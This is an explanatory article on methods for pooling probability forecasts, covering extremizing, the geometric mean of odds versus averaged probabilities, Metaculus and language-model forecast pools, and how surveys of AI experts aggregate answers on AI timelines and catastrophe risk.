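In 2021 Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a factor without using any outcomes. In their setup, an analyst commits to a pooling rule, and an adversary then decides what each expert knows, so as to make the rule do as badly as possible. The analyst knows the prior and moves the average away from it. For n experts, the best factor is

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

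This factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows. On a scale where 0 is the accuracy of the prior alone and 1 is the accuracy of someone with everyone's evidence, the rule guarantees only about 2.6/n for a large group of n experts, compared with 1.9/n for a plain average. With 50 experts, that is roughly 0.05, compared with 0.04.

The result requires a condition called projective substitutes, which roughly means that each extra expert adds less than the one before. Toby Ord proposed a card game that violates this condition. A dealer gives A, B and C one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. If A and B each look at their own card and give C a 50% chance of winning, neither can have the king. C is therefore certain to win, but any average of the two forecasts is still 50%.

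The theorem also concerns averages of expected values, with squared error as the penalty. A probability is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. But log odds are not expected values, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to averages of log odds. Neyman thought it unclear what a "prior" should be in that setting and recommended estimating the factor from data.

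### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

Also in 2021, the researcher Jaime Sevilla urged forecasters to make the geometric mean of odds their default. Sevilla cited external Bayesianity, the 2014 test and the formula's sensitivity to extreme forecasts, which may come from well-informed insiders. Sevilla granted that the choice often matters little. When forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the two formulas typically differ by no more than three percentage points.

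Alex Mennen argued the opposite in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. One argument was that if exactly one of A, B and C must happen, taking the geometric mean of the odds for each separately can produce probabilities that don't sum to 1. Another was that an extreme probability is not a sign of strong evidence. If a coin is about to be flipped 20 times, an expert who thinks it is fair gives every sequence a chance of about one in a million. An expert who gives one sequence a 10% chance is making a far more surprising claim, even though 10% is a less extreme probability.

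Mennen also argued that averaging probabilities limits the damage from one bad source, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, while log odds have no limits. This protection works badly for rare events. A commenter imagined ten people estimating a lottery ticket's chance of winning. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The average is 1%, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 in 20 million. But if the tenth person has looked up something the others only guessed at, the average may be closer to the truth.

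The case for averaging probabilities is strongest when the forecasts will guide a decision. Ord compared a sure gain of 10 with a gamble on gaining 500, which one expert considers 10% likely and another 0.1% likely. The gamble is worth 25 under the average probability and about 5 under the geometric mean of odds. If one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, 25 is the correct expected value. If the second expert instead said one in a billion, the gamble would still be worth about 25 under the average but almost nothing under the geometric mean.

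The pooled forecast depends on which probabilities the analyst averages. If two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, they expect it to last 10 and 1,000 years, an average of 505. Averaging the annual chances first gives 5.05%, and so an expected life of about 20 years. A linear pool of the experts' full distributions over lifespans gives 505 years, because it allows for the second expert being right in every year.

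Mennen went too far in claiming that averaging log odds is never correct. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, showed that geometric pooling can give the same result as Bayesian updating on the experts' opinions, and that the two are equivalent under certain assumptions. Another commenter simulated calibrated experts who see the same evolving evidence at different, unknown times. More extreme forecasts tend to come from experts who looked later and know more, and averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities. Sevilla later came to favour averaging probabilities when they come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and Mennen withdrew the word "senseless" for averaging log odds because the method performed well in practice.

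### The evidence from Metaculus

Much of that practical evidence came from Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people forecast events. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", the median of its users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. At the time of the dispute, the weight of the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, was proportional to e^√n. With 78 forecasters, the newest forecast had 13 times the weight of the 39th.

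A median is robust to outliers, but it can be less coherent than either pool. For the three experts who disagreed about A, B and C, the medians are 25% each, so they add up to 75% instead of 100%.

A forecaster called Simon M compared the formulas on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions:

| | Brier score, recency weights | Log score, recency weights | Log score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.409 |
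| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.417 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.430 |
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

Weighting mattered more than the formula. Even the average probability, when weighted by recency, had a better log score than any of these formulas with equal weights. This makes sense on a platform where old forecasts stay in the pool after the news has changed.

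The advantage of the geometric mean of odds is partly an effect of extremizing. The geometric mean usually gives more extreme results than the average probability, and Metaculus forecasts had been underconfident, so Mennen expected the advantage to vanish once each formula used its best extremizing factor. Sevilla tested this on 899 questions, with factors chosen in hindsight of 1.55 for the geometric mean and 1.60 for the average probability. The log scores were 0.350 and 0.355, which reduced the gap from 0.022 to 0.005 and mostly confirmed Mennen's expectation.

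Sevilla also tried Neyman and Roughgarden's factor on log odds, despite the gap in the theory. The log score was 0.351 with a prior of 50% and 0.340 with a prior of 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes". Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, but it had been fairly stable.

Whether extremizing helps on future questions is less clear. By Metaculus's measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards. When Simon M repeatedly chose the extremizing factor that worked best on the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones, the results over about 200 questions were almost the same as without extremizing. Users of a public platform can also see one another's forecasts, so they probably share more information than forecasters who work alone.

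The scoring rule doesn't determine which pool to use either. Neyman pointed out that the linear pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement in Brier score over picking an expert at random, and the log pool does the same for the log score. With forecasts of 10% and 50%, the linear pool's 30% improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. But on Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds beat the average on both scores.

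Metaculus described two pools for questions about AI, the recency-weighted median and a "Metaculus Prediction" that weights forecasters by past performance and extremizes. In *metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, an analysis from April 2023, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.210 on AI questions and 0.127 on all questions. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. An extremizing factor fitted to the whole platform may therefore work poorly on AI questions.

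### When each formula is exactly right

The dispute did not settle which formula suits which situation. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) answered this for two sources in *Every pooling rule has its world* by specifying how the evidence arises and deriving the correct probability.

Averaging probabilities gives the exact answer when only one of several cases applies and each source gives the probability for one of them. Suppose a question about "Cambridge" is equally likely to mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of "yes" is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, the overall probability is 55%.

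Multiplying the odds is exact when the sources have independent evidence and a prior of 50%. Reports of 30% and 80% then combine to 63%. With any other prior, multiplying two reports counts the prior odds twice, so the analyst must divide by them once.

The geometric mean of odds, which gives 57% here, gives the correct probability when both sources have the same evidence. This is weak support for the method, because two calibrated sources with the same evidence report the same number, and the ordinary average returns that number too. The geometric mean is also correct when the sources have independent evidence but are both overconfident, each reporting twice the log odds that their evidence justifies. Averaging the two log odds halves their sum, which corrects the overconfidence.

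Tammet and colleagues simulated these cases and measured how much worse each formula's log score was than that of the correct probability. The figures are in bits per question, which means logarithms to base 2:

| | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two alternatives applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

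In these simulations, the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds mattered much less than whether to treat the evidence as independent. Counting correct yes-or-no calls would not have revealed these differences, because for two forecasts the three formulas always give results on the same side of 50%.

Partly shared evidence is harder to correct for. When each source had one shared and one private observation, the best factor was 1.2, which still left a loss of 0.044 bits. No single factor gives the correct odds in every case. Suppose the prior is 50%, the shared observation favours the event by 4 to 1, and each private observation counts against it by 3 to 1. Each source then reports odds of 4 to 3, or 57%, but the correct odds are 4 to 9, or 31%, because the shared observation should count once and both private ones should count too. Extremizing would move the pool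 further from the correct answer. If all three observations favour the event, each source reports 12 to 1 and the correct odds are 36 to 1, so extremizing helps.

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, asked what an analyst can guarantee with two forecasts and no knowledge of the prior or the evidence. They measured how much the analyst's expected squared error exceeds that of someone who knows both. If the experts' signals are independent given the state of the world, a formula that adds weighted log odds keeps this excess error to at most 0.0255, and no formula can guarantee less than about 0.0234. If the signals can overlap in any way, the best guarantee is 0.25, which the analyst can get by ignoring the experts and always answering 50%.

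### Pools of language models

Language models can produce many forecasts cheaply, but models with similar training may use much of the same information and make many of the same errors. ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests models on questions whose answers aren't yet known, included pools from the start. Its creators took nine forecasts per question, from three models with three prompting strategies each, and compared the median, the geometric mean and an average in log odds. In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as a human crowd. More recently, Aitchison and colleagues found that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated, so a weaker model whose forecasts differ more from the rest may improve a pool more than a stronger one.

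In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They took ForecastBench forecasts made by 70 models between July 2024 and June 2026 and formed 16 groups of models that had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they set aside the model with the best Brier score and pooled every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted weights on half the questions and tested them on the rest.

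| | Groups where at least one pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that matched or beat it | Pairs better than both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear rule | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds rule | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Average probability | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The figure of 11 groups overstates what a user could expect, because it counts a group as a success if any pair did well on the test questions. A user would have to choose the pair in advance, and only 28% of pairs succeeded. But Peng and colleagues also picked the best model by its test score, which makes it harder to beat. The split may have helped the learned rules, because the related parts of some questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one, could fall on both sides of it.

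The learned linear rule is also more flexible than a linear pool, because its weights need not sum to 1. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%, which helps if models tend to overestimate the probability of "yes". The learned log-odds rule can extremize, but it leaves two forecasts of 50% at 50% whatever the weights. This difference may explain part of the linear rule's lead, though Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating single models could not generally account for the gains from pairing.

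Larger pools added little. The learned linear rule succeeded in 12 groups with three models and in 11 with four or five. It did particularly well on finance questions, where the best models had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%. On politics questions, the best models scored between 0.075 and 0.111 and were much harder for weaker pairs to match.

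## 2016 to 2026: how surveys of AI experts combine their answers

Surveys of AI experts mostly ask about events that may be decades away, so we can't yet score the answers to find the most accurate way of pooling them. Organizers choose a formula on other grounds, and their choice can change the headline result. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew replies from 2,778 of the researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before.

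### From three answers to one timeline

The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent therefore supplies three points on a curve of probability against time.

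The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Curves of this family start at zero on the survey date and have two adjustable numbers, which the analysts set to minimize the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. Finally, they average the fitted curves year by year:

P(feasible by year t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's fitted probability for year t. This is a linear pool with equal weights, and the headline date is the year the pooled probability crosses 50%. A smaller random group answers a similar question about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

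| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Respondents | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Respondents | 97 | 202 | 774 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that put the 50% date for human-level machine intelligence at 2060. A small group from the 2016 survey also answered again, and their pooled date had moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that chance could explain. The results of the 2024 round were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025.

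The date 2047 is the median of the pooled distribution, not the median respondent's date. Readers can easily confuse the two when a review such as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls 2047 a "median estimate". That review also wrongly defines the milestone as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. This much lower bar comes from an older questionnaire, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints.

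An example with two imaginary respondents shows the effect of averaging. One is sure the milestone will come between 2027 and 2047, and the other is sure it will come between 2067 and 2107. Each considers every date in their own range equally likely.

| Chance that the milestone has arrived | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2031 | 2050 |
| 50% | 2047 to 2067 | 2062 |
| 90% | 2099 | 2074 |

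The linear pool reaches 10% in 2031 because the first respondent gives 20% by then and the second gives 0%. It would still reach 10% in 2031 even if the second respondent expected the milestone in 3000. An early 10% date in a survey can likewise come from a minority who expect the milestone soon, even if most respondents consider it very unlikely by then.

The quantile average reaches 10% in 2050, midway between the respondents' 10% dates of 2029 and 2071. It spreads probability evenly from 2047 to 2077, so two-thirds of its probability falls in the twenty years that both respondents rule out. The log pool is undefined because every date gets zero probability from at least one respondent. Taking the geometric mean of odds separately for each "by year t" question gives 0% until 2047 and 100% from 2067, but it is undefined between those years because one respondent says 100% and the other 0%.

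### Changing only the pooling rule

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, encountered the same difficulties in the 2023 data. Averaging years fails because some respondents think the milestone may never come. Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years. This does no harm in a linear pool, where such a respondent keeps contributing a probability of about 0%, but it badly distorts an average of dates. For a 50% chance of full automation of labor, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Three "never" answers among the roughly 390 people who got this version of the question would be enough to produce a mean of about that size.

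The geometric mean of odds fails because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer can't tell the difference. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme probabilities with less extreme ones. Raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90% made the geometric mean of odds roughly match the linear pool. Adamczewski found that much clipping hard to justify, particularly because respondents were asked for dates at the 10% and 90% levels.

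That left the mean and the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski compared them on six questions, using the same gamma curves for both. In every case the median was lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later ones, so it gave a more concentrated distribution. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) shows the same pattern. The AI researchers in that survey gave a mean probability of 22.8% that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2030, and a median of 10%. For 2050 both were about 50%, and for 2060 the median was slightly higher, at 58.7% against 56.8%.

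The raw answers on high-level machine intelligence give a rough idea of how much the choice of pooling rule matters. Among respondents who gave years, the linear pool reached 50% after 17 years, and the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the linear pool reached 50% after 34 years, and the median probability for 40 years ahead was 50%. Replacing the mean with the median therefore moves the date by three to six years, compared with 17 to 20 years for changing the form of the question. The rule matters more for full automation of labor, where the mean probability for 50 years ahead was 24.7% and the median was 10%.

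Adamczewski preferred the median, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, because it gives the same curve whether taken across probabilities or across dates. The two curves can differ when the number of respondents is even, because the median is then the average of the two middle answers. For the two imaginary respondents, the median of the probabilities is the linear pool and the median of the dates is the quantile average. In a large survey, the two middle answers are usually so close that the difference doesn't matter.

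The geometric mean of odds was usable for another set of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Atkinson fitted gamma curves to the individual forecasts and pooled them this way, which gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2104. Atkinson considered this "pretty similar" to the published aggregate.

Adamczewski also criticized the gamma curves. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points, and the fitting method often matches only two of them. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimated that over 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but using curves that pass through all three points barely changed the pooled result. Linear pooling limits the effect of such errors, because this one shifts a single answer among hundreds by about ten percentage points, whereas in log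 odds it shifts that answer from 2.2 to 8.5.

### Single probabilities of catastrophe

Experts answer questions about catastrophe with a single probability, so no curve has to be fitted. But the choice of summary statistic matters more, because the answers range from a fraction of a percent to 50% or higher. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of 3.5%. The 50% answer contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points.

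The real answers are skewed in the same way. These are the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues:

| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| High-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

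The same set of answers can thus be reported as "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" or "AI researchers put the risk at 16%". The median shows what a typical respondent thinks. If each respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better guide to a decision, as in Ord's gamble.

The event in the third question is one way the event in the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet the mean and median answers to the third question are both higher. Different random groups answered the two questions, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. No pooling formula can correct this inconsistency.

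Answers of exactly 0% affect the geometric mean of odds far more than the mean or median. If the person who said 0.1% had said 0%, the geometric mean of odds would drop to zero, while the mean and median would stay at 13.2% and 5%. Rounding also affects the geometric mean of odds, but less. It would be 5.4% if that person had rounded up to 1%, and 0.9% if they really meant one in a million. The mean would stay between 13.2% and 13.4% in all these cases. Grace suspects that many of the survey's 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that this makes no difference to the median and very little to the mean.

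Grace thinks that people who answered 5% did not just mean "almost never", because someone with 0.0001% in mind would naturally type 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere and the 5% answers were not. But people favour round numbers, so the median moves in jumps. A modest shift in opinion can double it from 5% to 10%, as between the first and third questions, while a larger one may not change it.

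### Medians at the Forecasting Research Institute

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It reported each group's median separately. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Averaging the two would give 1.7%, which represents neither group. Separate medians show the gap between the groups, and a few very high answers have little effect on them.

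The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also keeps its groups separate. It launched publicly in November 2025 with 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes regular surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside superforecasters and the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarizes the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, which provides the newest timeline. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median date was 2047.

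The panel's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2047 are not directly comparable, so the later date doesn't show that experts had grown more cautious. The panel's question leaves out physical work and asks about the panelists' agreement, and its date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and 2050 as the median date if it comes, gives a 40% chance by 2050. Their unconditional 50% date falls in the late 2050s. This calculation describes one person who gave both median answers and may not hold for the panel as a whole, because the median of a product generally differs from the product of the medians.

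For some questions, the institute reports means. When asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, experts gave an average probability of 35% to the level of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. Unlike medians, means always sum to 100% across all the levels.

The median of experts' ratios can differ from the ratio of their medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the experts' median forecasts are a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent and then took the median, which was 67%. This matches the ratio of the two medians, 10% to 15%. But if three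 people put the AI risk at 1%, 10% and 20% and the total risk at 10%, 12% and 80%, the median share is 25%, while the ratio of the medians is 83%.

The panel's best-known error was misdescribing an average. It asked members to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to reality. The first report presented the average answer for the "rapid" scenario, 23%, as a probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal explains why this is wrong. One expert may be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid". Another may see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid". Both answer 23%, but only the second thinks a majority might choose "rapid". The institute rewrote the sentence after the criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing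 LEAP* (2025), and the report now gives the figure as a predicted share of panelists.

Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked soon, unlike AI Impacts' long-range dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. Because the error was so large and so common, changing the formula for combining answers would not remove it if the result stayed within the range of typical answers.

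### Who answers, and how the question is put

The wording of the questions has changed the results more than the pooling method has. The 2023 survey's dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Only the questions about high-level machine intelligence tell respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only those about full automation have them think about particular jobs first.

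Adamczewski treats the two milestones as versions of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. With medians and the more flexible curves, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. People had been choosing one result even when the two were kept separate. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either milestone, and six of those gave only the earlier date.

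The largest wording effect on record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's own work on existential risk. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that a change of wording altered people's estimates by a factor of 750,000. The lower estimates came from college graduates who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that only one study has found such an extreme effect, and that nobody knows whether the resulting answers are more accurate. AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject do not give lower estimates than other AI researchers, although they might be expected to if reflection had the same effect as the examples.

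Critics also object that 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and that worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median extinction risk as the whole sample, 5%. This is good evidence that the median does not depend on safety enthusiasts. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which depends on how many people gave very high answers.

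Recruitment can greatly affect a survey's results when people volunteer. In a forecasting survey about AI in 2025, the median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of these forecasters saw more than a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. In AI Impacts' much broader sample, 38% gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. The volunteers' median forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2025 were about right, so their early dates are not obviously worse, but the two groups clearly differ.

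A pooled curve can also make experts look more united than they are. AI Impacts' graphs show a narrow band around the average, which indicates how precisely the survey measured that average. The band narrowed in 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. Adamczewski found that answers about full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 formed one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a pooled probability in the middle reflects hardly anyone's view. The respondents seem not to have noticed this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about high-level machine intelligence, only 10% said "a lot".

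Adamczewski's remedy is to publish the range of answers along with the pool. When experts estimated the chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 60%.
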